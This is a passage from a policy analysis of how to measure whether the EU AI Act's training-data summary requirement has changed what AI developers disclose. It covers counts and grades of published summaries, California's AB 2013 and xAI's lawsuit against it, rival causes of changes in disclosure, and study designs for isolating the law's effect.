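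The specification gap is the difference between what a rule is meant to achieve and the information it requires. Shen and colleagues argue that a photographer who wants to know whether a company trained a model on her pictures needs a way to submit a picture and get a yes or no. They call this membership access and find that no current policy requires it. Every provider could therefore complete the EU's template perfectly without answering her question. A researcher who wants to know whether the Act helps people like her should count how many of them can get an answer, in addition to scoring the completed templates.

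The enforcement gap is the difference between what a rule requires and what authorities can get companies to do. It includes companies that publish nothing and companies that publish something untrue, which is harder to detect. Testing a model can sometimes reveal that the developer used a particular text, but failing to extract the text doesn't prove that the developer didn't use it, because a model can retain material without reproducing it. Showing that a list of sources is complete is even harder, because the tester has to guess what might be missing.

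Developers also have a reason to be vague, because a precise account of their data can help copyright holders sue them. The Act could therefore increase coverage while the risk of lawsuits reduces specificity. A single combined score might then show no change, so researchers should report the two separately.

The outcome gap is the difference between publishing the required information and changing the behaviour that affects people. Scoring documents measures only what developers publish, so a study of whether they respect more opt-outs would also need websites' records of crawlers' visits.

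A study of disclosure may not need to measure this much if its only purpose is to check whether developers do what the law orders. The Act orders them to publish a summary, and the Commission's template specifies the topics, so I think existence and coverage are the right things to measure for that purpose. A photographer can't use a summary that doesn't exist, and existence and coverage are also easier to judge consistently than specificity.

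Article 53 requires a "sufficiently detailed summary", so developers must give specifics as well as publish a summary. Checking only whether the summary exists is also almost useless for measuring change. Nobody could complete the template before July 2025, so the "before" value is zero for every developer. If 12 out of 20 developers now publish a completed template, a before-and-after comparison gives an increase of 60 percentage points, even if everything in those templates was already public elsewhere.

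A better approach is to count facts instead of forms. A researcher could list the facts that the template requires, such as the crawler's name or whether the developer trained on user data, and check whether each was public anywhere before and after the duty began. Suppose a developer disclosed four of ten such facts in 2024 and nine in 2026, including three of the original four. It has added six facts and dropped one, but a count of completed forms would not show the dropped fact.

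This also makes pairing easier, because the documents no longer have to match. Some facts, like the name of a crawler, belong to the provider and can stay the same across models. Others, like the date of the newest training data, belong to a single model. For model-specific facts, the researcher can check whether the provider disclosed them for its flagship model within, for example, a month of release. The fourth premise holds in this limited form, which covers whether required facts are public and, with careful human checking, how precise they are.

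The method has a bias of its own, because old disclosures are harder to find than new ones. Before the template, information about training data could be anywhere on a company's website, but the form puts it in one place. For six companies that submitted no report in 2025, the Index's team compared its own search with an AI agent's. On average, the agent found relevant information that the team had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information that the team had found on eight. If researchers overlook a fact on an old web page and then see it in the 2026 form, they will count it as new and overstate the law's effect. To limit this error, they should use both people and software to search archived copies of the whole website from the "before" date, as thoroughly as they read the form.

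## What AI developers have published under the Act so far

Nobody has yet counted disclosed facts across developers in this way, but several people have counted training-data summaries. The EU keeps no central register of these summaries, so each count covers only the ones someone found. The longest list is *GPAI Training Transparency*, a web page by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin. The lab tracks the summaries it has found and the models it thinks should have one but don't.

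### From no leading developers to six

In December 2025, Open Future looked at three families of models released since the duty began: OpenAI's GPT-5 in August, Google's Gemini 3 in November and Mistral's 3-series in early December. It found no meaningful summary for any of them, only a sentence or a paragraph about training data in each model's documentation. All three companies had explicitly accepted the duty by signing the Code of Practice. Open Future suspected that each was delaying until a competitor published the first full summary.

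A month later, Blankvoort and colleagues searched more systematically. They used search engines and AI search tools, then went through model pages, companies' legal pages and technical reports by hand. They started with six leading developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) and found nothing. An index of open-source AI then helped them find four summaries, from Hugging Face, SpeakLeash, Bria and the Swiss AI Initiative, which makes Apertus. They also graded Microsoft's Phi-4 file, which brought the total to five. (The paper's abstract dates this count to 12 January 2026 and its text to 20 January.)

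That month, Google and OpenAI told Euractiv, a news outlet that covers EU politics, that they were still working to understand the requirements, according to Blankvoort and colleagues. Mistral didn't reply. Within a week of the date the duty took effect, Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, had reported that developers didn't know how to list the domains they had crawled. They were unsure whether to work out the top 10% separately for text, images and other types of data or for everything together. But this affects only one field of the form, and a company could have filled in the rest.

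In March the leading developers still had no summaries that anyone could find. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, argued that well-funded companies should be able to do what small research teams had already done. Later that month, ADAPT Centre's announcement *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* still reported four providers with a summary, all with small or open-source models.

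By mid-July, Maynard had found training-data summaries for 11 models from seven developers, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, but none from Anthropic, Mistral or xAI (*What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*). His list omits at least one summary, Bria's, which Blankvoort and colleagues had found in January. On 7 August, five days after enforcement began, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) raised the total to 39. By then Anthropic, Mistral and xAI had all published summaries. By 2 December the total was 80.

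| Date | Who counted | Summaries found | Judged missing | Leading developers with a summary (out of six) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Blankvoort and colleagues | 5 | Not counted | 0 |
| Mid-July 2026 | Maynard | 11 (models covered) | Not counted | 3 |
| 7 August 2026 | AI Accountability Lab | 39 | 20 | 6 |
| 2 December 2026 | AI Accountability Lab | 80 | 46 | 6 |

The last column is the best evidence because it follows the same six companies throughout. The Dublin researchers had been looking for these companies' summaries since January, so more thorough searching probably explains little of the rise from none in March to six in August. However, Meta may have had nothing to publish in January, since the tracker doesn't list any Meta models as missing a summary.

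### The count doubled and the share did not rise

The lab's two most recent counts also give the share of models that have a summary, out of all those for which it either found one or thinks one is missing:

- 7 August: 39 ÷ (39 + 20) = 66%
- 2 December: 80 ÷ (80 + 46) = 63%

The two percentages describe different sets of models, because the lab was adding models to both lists as it searched further and as developers released new ones. Comparing them therefore does not establish that compliance stalled once enforcement began. Neither percentage is a reliable measure of compliance, as the figures for individual developers on AI Accountability Lab's page show.

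| Developer | Summaries found | Models judged to lack one |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 6 |
| OpenAI | 7 | 4 |
| Mistral | 5 | 2 |
| Google | 2 | 14 |
| IBM | 0 | 4 |

Microsoft published 20 of the summaries, a quarter of the total. Twelve of them are for models it released before August 2025, such as Phi-1 and Phi-2 from 2023, which don't need a summary until August 2027. The lab counts older models that have a summary but doesn't intend to count those without one as missing, which inflates the share of models with summaries. Without Microsoft's 12 older models, the December figure falls to 68 out of 114, or 60%.

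The share may look too low because Google publishes one document for a whole family of models. AI Accountability Lab criticises this practice because models in the same family can differ a good deal in how Google trained them. If Google's two documents covered its other 14 models, the share would rise to 80 out of 112, or 71%. That assumption is generous, since the 14 include video and robotics models, but it shows how much the result depends on what counts as a separate model.

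Neither list includes GPT-5, one of the models Open Future had complained about. They also include no models from the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu or Moonshot, although the lab noted in August that all three had recently released models.

Counting developers instead of models gives a much higher figure. Of the 32 developers in the December lists, 28 (88%) have at least one summary. The other four are IBM, Writer, the Italian company Almawave and the American software company ServiceNow. The absence of IBM and Writer is surprising because they gained the most in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. Evidently, a company can become more open about its models without publishing a summary, or at least one that can be found.

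The lab's researchers say they found some summaries almost by accident. OpenAI links to its summaries from a general help page about the AI Act, not from each model's documentation, and other companies' summaries were several links deep. "Missing" therefore means that people who looked hard for a summary didn't find one, which is a problem for a photographer even if the summary exists.

### Which models have a summary

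The table lists models from three developers, the month each model came out, and whether AI Accountability Lab had found a summary for it by 2 December 2026.

| Developer | Model | Released | Summary found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | No |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | No |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | No |
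| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | No |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | Yes |
| Anthropic | Eight others, including Opus 5 | Spring 2026 or later | Yes |
| OpenAI | GPT-OSS | August 2025 | No |
| OpenAI | Sora 2 | September 2025 | No |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Yes |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Yes |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Luna | By early August 2026 | Yes |
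| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | By early August 2026 | No |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | Yes |
| Mistral | Devstral 2 | December 2025 | No |

The table shows no summaries for Anthropic's models up to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and one for every listed model from Opus 4.7 onwards. Opus 4.7 was on the market by 17 April 2026, when a *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) had already covered two concerns of the model's users, training data and the storage of conversations. The table might suggest that Anthropic changed its policy in April 2026, well before enforcement.

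But the dates in the table are for the models' releases rather than their summaries. Maynard found nothing from Anthropic in mid-July, and the lab was discussing several Anthropic summaries by 7 August. Anthropic therefore probably posted its first summaries between those dates, about three months after it released Opus 4.7. Enforcement began on 2 August, within that period, so we can't tell whether Anthropic published before or after it began. Anthropic may also have published earlier and Maynard missed it, as he missed Bria.

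Mistral's and xAI's first summaries seem to date from the same few weeks, although Mistral Large 3 had been on the market since December. Google and OpenAI published earlier. Google's summary for Gemini 3 Pro appeared between March and mid-July, and a version of OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5 existed by 26 June. At least these two companies published before the regulator could fine them, though months after the duty began to apply to their new models.

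Maynard thought the companies missing from his list were mostly using the extra time the Act allows for older models. That doesn't explain Anthropic's absence, because the company released Opus 4.1 three days after the duty took effect and several more models in the following months. Anthropic could perhaps argue that these are modified versions of Claude Opus 4, which came out in May 2025 and doesn't need a summary until August 2027, but there is no sign that it has. The lab accepts a similar argument in principle for OpenAI. If GPT-5.6 Luna is the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol, Sol may not need its own summary unless the two differ significantly.

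Release dates don't cleanly separate the OpenAI and Mistral models that have summaries from those that don't. Mistral released Large 3 and Devstral 2 in the same month and has a summary for only one of them. A researcher who sorted models into "before" and "after" by release date would get a clear result for Anthropic but a confusing one for OpenAI and Mistral.

### What the summaries contain and leave out

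By December, the lab had graded 64 of the 80 summaries for transparency and usefulness. For transparency, 46 received a C or C+. Usefulness grades were lower, and 27 summaries received a D+ or below, including every graded summary from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

Ten summaries have at least a B+ on both scores. They come from six developers: Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative, OpenLLM France, Bria, Hugging Face and Domyn. None of them is among the largest AI companies. Adobe is the only big company to get more than a C+ for usefulness, with a B+ for its Firefly image models.

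Part of the contrast between small and large developers comes from what each had to report. According to Maynard, Apertus and SmolLM3, Hugging Face's model, used no licensed data, no user data and no pages crawled by their developers. Most of the hardest questions therefore didn't apply to them, and the grading method excludes such questions. The amount of text alone doesn't prevent a good summary. SmolLM3 has only 3 billion parameters, but its training text falls in the same top size band as GPT-5.5's.

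The most serious omission is the list of crawled domains. The template requires one from any provider that crawls the web, but in August AI Accountability Lab found that no provider had named the websites it crawled. Uncertainty about how to rank the domains might explain an imperfect list, but not a missing one. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly taking users' comments to train Claude, and nobody can check that allegation against Anthropic's summary.

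Open Future predicted that the lists, if companies published them, would be nearly identical, because all the big developers train on more or less everything publicly available. If so, publishing them would reveal few trade secrets. No company has published a list so far, so the prediction can't yet be tested.

Many summaries also list Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, but not the version the developer used. Common Crawl releases its archive in dated batches, so a publisher that knew the version could check whether its pages were included. Some companies, including Mistral, left out the name of their own crawler, which website owners need in order to block it.

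Other answers are too vague to act on. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content, which doesn't tell readers whether it used them for the model in question. The section on illegal material in the summary for xAI's Grok doesn't mention removing child sexual abuse images.

There are small signs of improvement. The usefulness grade for Microsoft's image model summaries rose from a D+ for MAI-Image-2 and MAI-Image-2.5 to a C for MAI-Image-2.6. But OpenAI's six graded summaries, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra, all have the same grades for transparency and usefulness. The Swiss AI Initiative told the researchers early in 2026 that it would take their criticisms into account next time, but the transparency grade for its next summary fell from an A to a B+.

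The grade for one model's summary can also change. Bria 3.2 had an A for usefulness in the January assessment and has an A+ on the current page, either because Bria revised its summary or because the lab revised its marking. A study of trends would have to score saved copies of every version by the same rules.

### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, describes the office's approach before then as very cooperative. He thinks the requests show that the office now expects companies to have their documentation ready.

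Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, gave more detail two days later in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026). The Commission had asked more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. It had contacted developers that hadn't published the training-data form and those that hadn't answered earlier informal questions about copyright. It had also asked some developers of the most advanced models about security. Virkkunen didn't name the companies, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

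Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a company risks a fine just for ignoring such a request. According to Euractiv, the Commission would first have to send a further request.

The lab found some developers' summaries only after the summer, though they may have been published earlier. On 7 August, MiniMax was the only Chinese developer whose summary the lab could find. By December, it had also found summaries from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent. These companies may have been responding to the requests or to the start of enforcement, but it's impossible to tell which from the dates. The lab still couldn't find a summary from IBM more than three months after the requests went out.

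The number of companies the Commission contacted is hard to reconcile with the lab's list, which by December included only four developers without a summary. Many companies may have published summaries in response, or most of the 30 may already have had one and the Commission wanted to know about other parts of their copyright compliance. The Commission may also be tracking developers that the lab isn't. Virkkunen's description fits all three explanations.

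### A second deadline rush

In 2018, about half of the websites that Degeling and colleagues studied edited their privacy policies in the month before the GDPR applied. AI developers also seem to have rushed to meet a deadline, but theirs was the start of enforcement. None of the six leading developers published a summary when the duty to do so began in August 2025. All six had published one by five days after enforcement began, and three of them apparently did so within the last few weeks.

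So far, the approaching start of enforcement seems to have mattered more than the duty itself. The GDPR studies could not test this difference. The pattern may not apply to other laws, since the wording of privacy policies barely changed when California began enforcing its privacy law.

Fear of fines is also only one possible reason for the delay. The template came out just nine days before the duty took effect, and a large developer with years of poorly recorded data might well have needed until the following summer to fill it in. It would then naturally have aimed for the next legal deadline. The Commission had also been talking to some companies for months before August 2026, so informal pressure may have persuaded some of them.

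Better dates would help choose between these explanations. The counts are based on when researchers found a summary, not when the developer posted it, so the rush may have been more or less sudden than it looks. Blankvoort and colleagues saved a copy of each summary in their January assessment, so at least those versions are on record. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026, *Recommendations*) ask the AI Office to add a publication date to the template and to host all the summaries in one place. With reliable dates, a researcher could test whether developers published in June, on 1 August or only after receiving a letter.

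Companies might have published some of the information in their summaries without the Act, and even exact dates wouldn't show how much. The documents that Open Future criticised in December 2025 suggest it could be quite a lot. Google's description of Gemini 3 Pro already listed public datasets, crawled pages, licensed data, user data, other acquired data and AI-generated data, the same six kinds of source as the template. Mistral had already named two products whose users' conversations it trained on. These companies had largely answered the template's basic yes-or-no questions before they published a summary. The domain lists, dataset versions and crawler names could have added much more, but developers left out those details most often.

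## Product changes and other events that could be mistaken for the law's effect

The fifth premise is that researchers can separate the AI Act's effect from everything else that changed what developers publish. Between OpenAI's page about GPT-4o in 2024 and its form for GPT-5.5 in 2026, the company's products changed, California introduced its own disclosure laws, and copyright lawsuits against AI developers continued. Some of these events would make the Act look more effective than it was, and others would hide its effect.

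### New models bring new documents

A developer that writes one document per model will publish more documents if it releases more models. Suppose a company released two models in 2024 and eight in 2026, and wrote a system card for each. It would have published four times as many system cards in 2026 without changing its disclosure policy. Developers can release models often enough for this to matter. AI Accountability Lab's lists of found and missing summaries have 15 entries for Anthropic models released since August 2025, or nearly one a month. The share of models with a document is therefore a safer measure than the number of documents.

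New model features also make documents longer. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* added questions about agent protocols, which are standards for connecting a model to other software, and about the intermediate text that some models produce before an answer. A developer whose model has these features has more to explain, whatever the law requires. Counting how many facts from a fixed list a document contains avoids most of this problem.

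Product changes can also reduce disclosure. According to the Index, developers disclose the least about computing power for the models that, by outside estimates, used the most. If size itself makes companies more secretive, each larger generation of models would bring less disclosure. But the Index compares 13 companies at one point in time, and the companies with the largest models may also have the most to lose to competitors.

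### When the mix of developers changes

Suppose that open developers, which let anyone download their models, disclose 60% of the facts on a researcher's list, and closed developers disclose 10%. In 2024, 40% of the developers in the sample are open, and in 2026, 70% are. The average rises by half:

2024: (0.4 × 60%) + (0.6 × 10%) = 30%

2026: (0.7 × 60%) + (0.3 × 10%) = 45%

No developer has changed its behaviour. The researcher can detect the error by recalculating the 2026 average with the 2024 shares, which gives 30% again, or by following the same developers in both years.

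A similar shift could soon lower the AI Accountability Lab's overall grades. By 2 December, 27 of the 64 graded summaries (42%) had a D+ or worse for usefulness. The lab had yet to grade 11 summaries for Microsoft models from before August 2025. If all 11 get a D+ or worse, as the two Phi summaries it has graded did, the share will rise to 38 out of 75 (51%). Summaries would then seem to have become less useful, even though the first 64 had not changed.

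Separate averages for open and closed developers may not be enough, because open developers differ so much from each other. In the 2025 Index, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. If more companies like the last three joined the sample, the average for open developers would fall.

The Act may also change the share of developers that release their models' parameters, because its partial exemption for open-source models gives them a reason to do so. If some released them for that reason, a researcher who held this share constant would remove part of the effect they were trying to measure.

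### California's training-data law

Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) is the rival cause that most resembles the EU's training-data duty. California enacted it in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, five months after the EU duty and seven months before EU enforcement. Developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians must post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. The law covers systems released since January 2022, including free ones. Unlike the EU law, it makes no special provision for small companies or open models, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

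The summary must address 12 topics, but the law doesn't define how much detail is enough. Shen and colleagues trace the vagueness to lobbying. An earlier draft required "a description" of the data, which lawmakers weakened to a high-level summary after companies objected. They later allowed companies to give general ranges for the amount of data. The result overlaps with the EU template but omits some of its most specific items:

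| Information | California | EU template |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate amount of data | Required | Required |
| Whether the developer licensed data | Required | Required |
| When it collected data | Required | Required |
| Whether it used AI-generated data | Required | Required |
| Whether the data include personal information | Required | Asks only about data from its users |
| Names of web crawlers | Not listed | Required |
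| Most-used websites | Not listed | Required |

AB 2013 has no penalty of its own and assigns no agency to enforce it. Shen and colleagues expect the state's attorney general to rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private citizens can also sue, but only if the missing disclosure cost them money, and they can't collect penalties. Still, California's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor and enforce AB 2013, so companies had reason to think someone might check.

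Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm's briefing from 16 January, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their documents under the law. Goodwin knew of none from other developers, but Shen and colleagues found one from Google the same month. OpenAI's document was short, while Anthropic's answered the 12 points one by one. Neither company named a specific dataset. OpenAI disclosed that its data "may be protected by copyright", but a photographer could not learn from this whether the company had used her pictures.

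These documents could easily distort a study of the AI Act. In its Californian summary, OpenAI disclosed using both user data and synthetic data. It also disclosed both facts in its EU form for GPT-5.5, so a researcher who compared only 2024 with August 2026 might attribute these disclosures to the EU law. OpenAI did not explain in the Californian summary how it collects public data, but it names its crawler in the EU form. AB 2013 can't explain that addition, though OpenAI may have named the crawler elsewhere. Saved copies of developers' websites from the first half of 2026 would show which facts were public before the EU forms appeared.

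### xAI's lawsuit

Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general in federal court in Los Angeles on 29 December 2025, three days before the state's AI training disclosure law took effect (Daily Journal, *Musk's xAI sues to block AI training disclosure law*, 2026). xAI argued that the law was too vague, compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment, and took its trade secrets in violation of the Fifth.

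On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continued. In extracts from his order published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he reasons that the summaries are probably commercial speech because they help people choose between AI products. Governments have more room to regulate such speech, but California must still show that the law directly serves a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. Bernal thought xAI had "a distinct possibility" of eventually winning on that point, but had not shown that it was likely to.

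An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, so the duty remained in force. By then xAI had posted its own California summary, which names broad categories such as public internet data. The company argues that even a partial account of its sources could give rivals useful information. California replies that xAI hasn't identified any specific trade secret it would have to reveal.

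If xAI wins the lawsuit, the pressure from California could weaken, and other developers might also remove or shorten their Californian summaries. A study covering that period could then underestimate the AI Act's effect, because the drop in American pressure to disclose would offset some of the increase in European pressure.

### Does this undermine the case for enforcement?

In January 2026, researchers could still find no EU summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, despite the prospect of large fines. Yet the same companies had written documents for a state law with no penalty of its own, which suggests that companies sometimes disclose for reasons other than fear of large fines.

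However, the Commission could not fine anyone until August 2026, while California could in principle take companies to court from 1 January. The companies may have cared more about whether anyone could already punish them than about the maximum fine. In that case, the Californian example still fits the idea that enforcement drives disclosure.

Another explanation is that a vaguer duty is cheaper to meet. Google wrote one brief statement covering its generative AI in everything from Search to YouTube, whereas the EU requires a detailed form that can differ from model to model. A company weighing its own interests would publish if:

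(chance of a penalty × size of the penalty) + harm to reputation > cost of publishing

In California, the likely penalty and the burden of complying were both small. In the EU, complying was more burdensome, and companies faced no penalty until August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines. This explanation is plausible and fits what the companies did, but it is untested because nobody has measured the likely penalties or the burden of complying.

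The burden of disclosure alone doesn't explain the delay well. In January, OpenAI could have copied most of its Californian answers into the EU form and left the difficult fields blank. It may have worried that blank fields would show the regulator what was missing, while under California's undefined standard it could argue that a vague text was complete. But by August, the leading developers had published EU forms without the required domain lists. The burden of disclosure therefore explains what they omitted better than it explains when they published. Preparation time may also have mattered, since developers had the final text of the Californian law 15 months before it applied, but had the EU template only nine days before.

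The evidence from California weakens the claim that developers disclose only under the threat of huge fines. But the approaching start of enforcement is still a good explanation for when the EU summaries appeared.

### Safety laws in California and New York

Another Californian law, SB 53, took effect on the same day as AB 2013 and mainly concerns safety. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) explains that developers must publish a report with each new model of that size. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, and can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

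SB 53 could lead developers to publish safety documents that a researcher might attribute to the EU's Code of Practice. The law is less likely to affect estimates for training-data summaries, because the reports it requires cover matters such as a model's uses and risks. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar requirements from January 2027 and could cause the same confusion in later studies. DLA Piper notes that state transparency laws have effects outside the state, because anyone can read a developer's website.

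xAI's lawsuit may affect these laws too. In Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, the argument is that such laws are easier to defend when they require facts rather than judgements. If so, the risk assessments under SB 53 may be more vulnerable in court than lists of data sources.

### Lawsuits and secrecy push disclosure down

A developer that names its sources risks copyright lawsuits, which can cost far more than California's penalties for disclosing nothing. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the copyright case *Bartz v. Anthropic*. California would have to penalise 600,000 violations at $2,500 each to collect as much. Shen and colleagues argue that a developer may rationally choose to break a disclosure rule rather than expose itself to a copyright claim.

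The EU summaries fit this argument. In August 2026, AI Accountability Lab found that none of them mentioned a data source then the subject of a lawsuit over AI training. But companies also hide their sources from competitors, and readers can't tell the motive from an omission alone.

Licensed data can help show whether developers withhold information because they fear lawsuits or because they want to protect commercial secrets. A developer that has paid to use a newspaper's archive has little reason to fear that the newspaper will sue over it. Only IBM named its licensed sources in the 2025 Index. Some of the others may have had none, but many AI companies are known to have licensed data, so commercial secrecy or confidentiality clauses probably explain many of the omissions. The amount of training data is also more useful to a competitor than to a copyright holder. If developers stopped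 disclosing the amount but continued to name their sources, secrecy would be the more likely reason.

Both pressures can hide an effect of the Act. Suppose a developer disclosed five of ten facts in 2024 and would have disclosed only three in 2026 without the law. If the Act keeps the number at five, a before-and-after comparison finds no change, although the law preserved two disclosures. Disclosure did decline at AI21 Labs, which reported the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its 2024 model, but none of these for its 2025 model. One company doesn't establish a general trend, and IBM disclosed much more in 2025 than in 2024 in the same competitive market.

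### Customers, investors and researchers push it up

Companies that sell mainly to other businesses took the top three places in the 2025 Index. Business customers may ask how a supplier built its model before they rely on it, which gives the supplier a reason to prepare documentation even without a law. If demand from businesses grew between 2024 and 2026, a before-and-after comparison would count some of the resulting disclosure as an effect of the Act.

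The evidence for this pressure is mixed. Amazon, another business-focused company, scored 39, slightly below the average. One company declined to take part in the Index because it thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a developer that serves businesses. Customers can also get answers privately. A researcher could test this explanation by checking whether companies with more business customers increased their disclosure faster, and whether new facts first appeared in sales documents.

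Investors similarly influence what companies disclose on some topics. A company that sells shares to the public must describe significant risks to its business, which may include lawsuits over training data. Disclosure can also attract investment, but mostly when it makes the product look good. Of the 13 companies in the Index, 12 published tests of what their models could do, while only four tested risks before release and reported the results at launch. Dated stock-market filings would show whether a company told investors a fact before putting it in an EU form.

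Researchers can change disclosure by asking for it. An earlier study by Wang and colleagues found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing by the end of 2024 about how they protected their models' parameters from theft, although they had promised the White House to do so. In the 2025 Index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed their protections, partly because the Index's team had asked. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures don't measure the team's influence exactly. A study of the Act should still record which disclosures followed a request.

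### Companies chose whether to sign the Code

Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice scored 11 points higher on the 2025 Index than those that did not. Most of that lead came from information about how people may use the models and what happens after release, such as usage policies, rather than information about training data. The signatories may have been the companies that already published more and expected to comply more easily. Such self-selection would make the Code look more effective than it is when researchers compare signatories with other companies.

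Suppose the signatories average 46 points before the Code and 52 afterwards, while the other companies go from 35 to 41. Both groups gained six points, so signing made no measurable difference. Researchers who compared only the later scores could wrongly attribute the 11-point gap to signing. To catch this error, they would need scores from before July 2025, when the Code appeared.

### How this compares with 2018

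Most of these problems are worse for the AI Act than they were for the GDPR studies. There are far fewer AI developers than there were websites in those studies, they release new products every few months, and the companies that draw attention change from year to year. California's first major privacy law took effect well after the GDPR, but its AB 2013 took effect between the date the AI Act's duties began to apply and the date set for their enforcement. The GDPR studies also had no equivalent of the Code of Practice, which let companies sort themselves into groups by choosing whether to sign.

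The underlying trends may also run in opposite directions. Privacy policies had been getting longer for years, so a simple before-and-after comparison tended to exaggerate the GDPR's effect on their length. Lawsuits and competition could be making AI developers more secretive, in which case the same kind of comparison would understate the AI Act's effect on disclosure.

Separating the law's effect from other causes is easier in some ways for the AI Act than it was for the GDPR. The rival laws list their required topics, so researchers can identify facts that only the EU form requires. The public reaction to the Cambridge Analytica scandal came with no such list, so researchers couldn't separate its effect from the GDPR's in this way. There are also few enough relevant AI developers for people to read every document and trace when each fact first appeared.

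| Rival cause | Likely bias in the estimated effect of EU rules | What would reveal it | Compared with 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More models and new abilities | Mostly upwards | Share of models with a document, and a fixed list of facts | Worse |
| A different mix of developers | Either way | Results for the same developers, or with fixed shares | Worse |
| AB 2013 | Upwards, or downwards if courts weaken it | Copies of websites from early 2026, and facts only the EU requires | Worse |
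| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Upwards for safety documents | Dates of the documents and the topics each law requires | Worse |
| Copyright lawsuits | Downwards | Whether developers hide sources more than legally harmless facts | Probably worse |
| Commercial secrecy | Downwards | Disclosure of licensed sources and amounts of data | Probably worse |
| Customers and investors | Mostly upwards | Dates of sales documents and stock-market filings | Unclear |
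| Requests from researchers | Upwards | A record of requests and the facts that followed | Worse |
| Choosing to sign the Code | Upwards for signatories | Scores from before July 2025 | New |
| Sudden public scandals | Usually upwards | Dates of news coverage and of new disclosures | Probably milder |

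## Comparisons that could isolate the AI Act's effect

If researchers can find a comparison group that the rival causes affect equally, they can account for those causes without measuring each one. Subtracting one group's change from the other's removes the effects of the lawsuits, the competition and the Californian law. For the AI Act, the comparison could use release dates, trends over time, separate items within a document, or models that developers don't offer in Europe. Each option requires an assumption about what would have happened without the Act, and AI developers can act in ways that make any of these assumptions false.

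### Models released on either side of 2 August 2025

Models put on the EU market before 2 August 2025 don't need a training-data summary until August 2027, but models released from that date on needed one immediately. If nothing else about disclosure changed that week, any difference in disclosure between models released just before and just after the cutoff would be an effect of the requirement.

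Economists call this design a regression discontinuity in time. In the ordinary version, a researcher compares people just above and just below a cut-off, such as students who narrowly passed or failed an entrance exam. The two groups are nearly alike because no student can control their score exactly.

Developers, however, can choose the exact day they release a model. In July 2025, a company with a model almost ready could have gained two more years to comply by releasing it before the deadline. If the most secretive companies did this, the models released afterwards would come from more open companies and would have more summaries, even if the duty changed nobody's behaviour. A cluster of releases in the last days of July would be a sign of this, although with so few developers it could also be chance.

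Companies can also change which side of the cut-off a model falls on by how they label it. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* warns that providers might present a "4.5" or "3.1" release as an update to an older model and so keep the later deadline. Researchers can't easily check this, because the official date a model arrived on the EU market is recorded in the summary itself, so a model without a summary has no official date.

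The width of the window is also a problem, because one week contains almost no models and several months leave time for other things to change. Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, for example, came out on either side of the date, and AI Accountability Lab lists no summary for either. Comparing them gives an effect of zero, but that shows only how Anthropic responded to a duty that nobody could yet enforce, which may be very different from the effect of the whole rule.

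Microsoft creates the opposite problem, because it has published summaries for a dozen older models well before they are due. If it did so because of the Act, the law has already affected the older models, and comparing them with newer ones understates its effect.

The same design wouldn't work for the start of enforcement on 2 August 2026, because from that date the AI Office could take action over a missing summary whether the model was released in July or August. To study that date, a researcher has to track when developers published their documents, regardless of when they released the models.

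### A monthly series with two dates

An interrupted time series uses the past as the comparison. The researcher measures an outcome at regular intervals, estimates its trend before an event, extends that trend past the event and compares the projection with what happened. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, demonstrate the method on Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began in January 2005. Using 59 months of hospital records, they estimated that the ban reduced admissions for acute coronary events by 11%.

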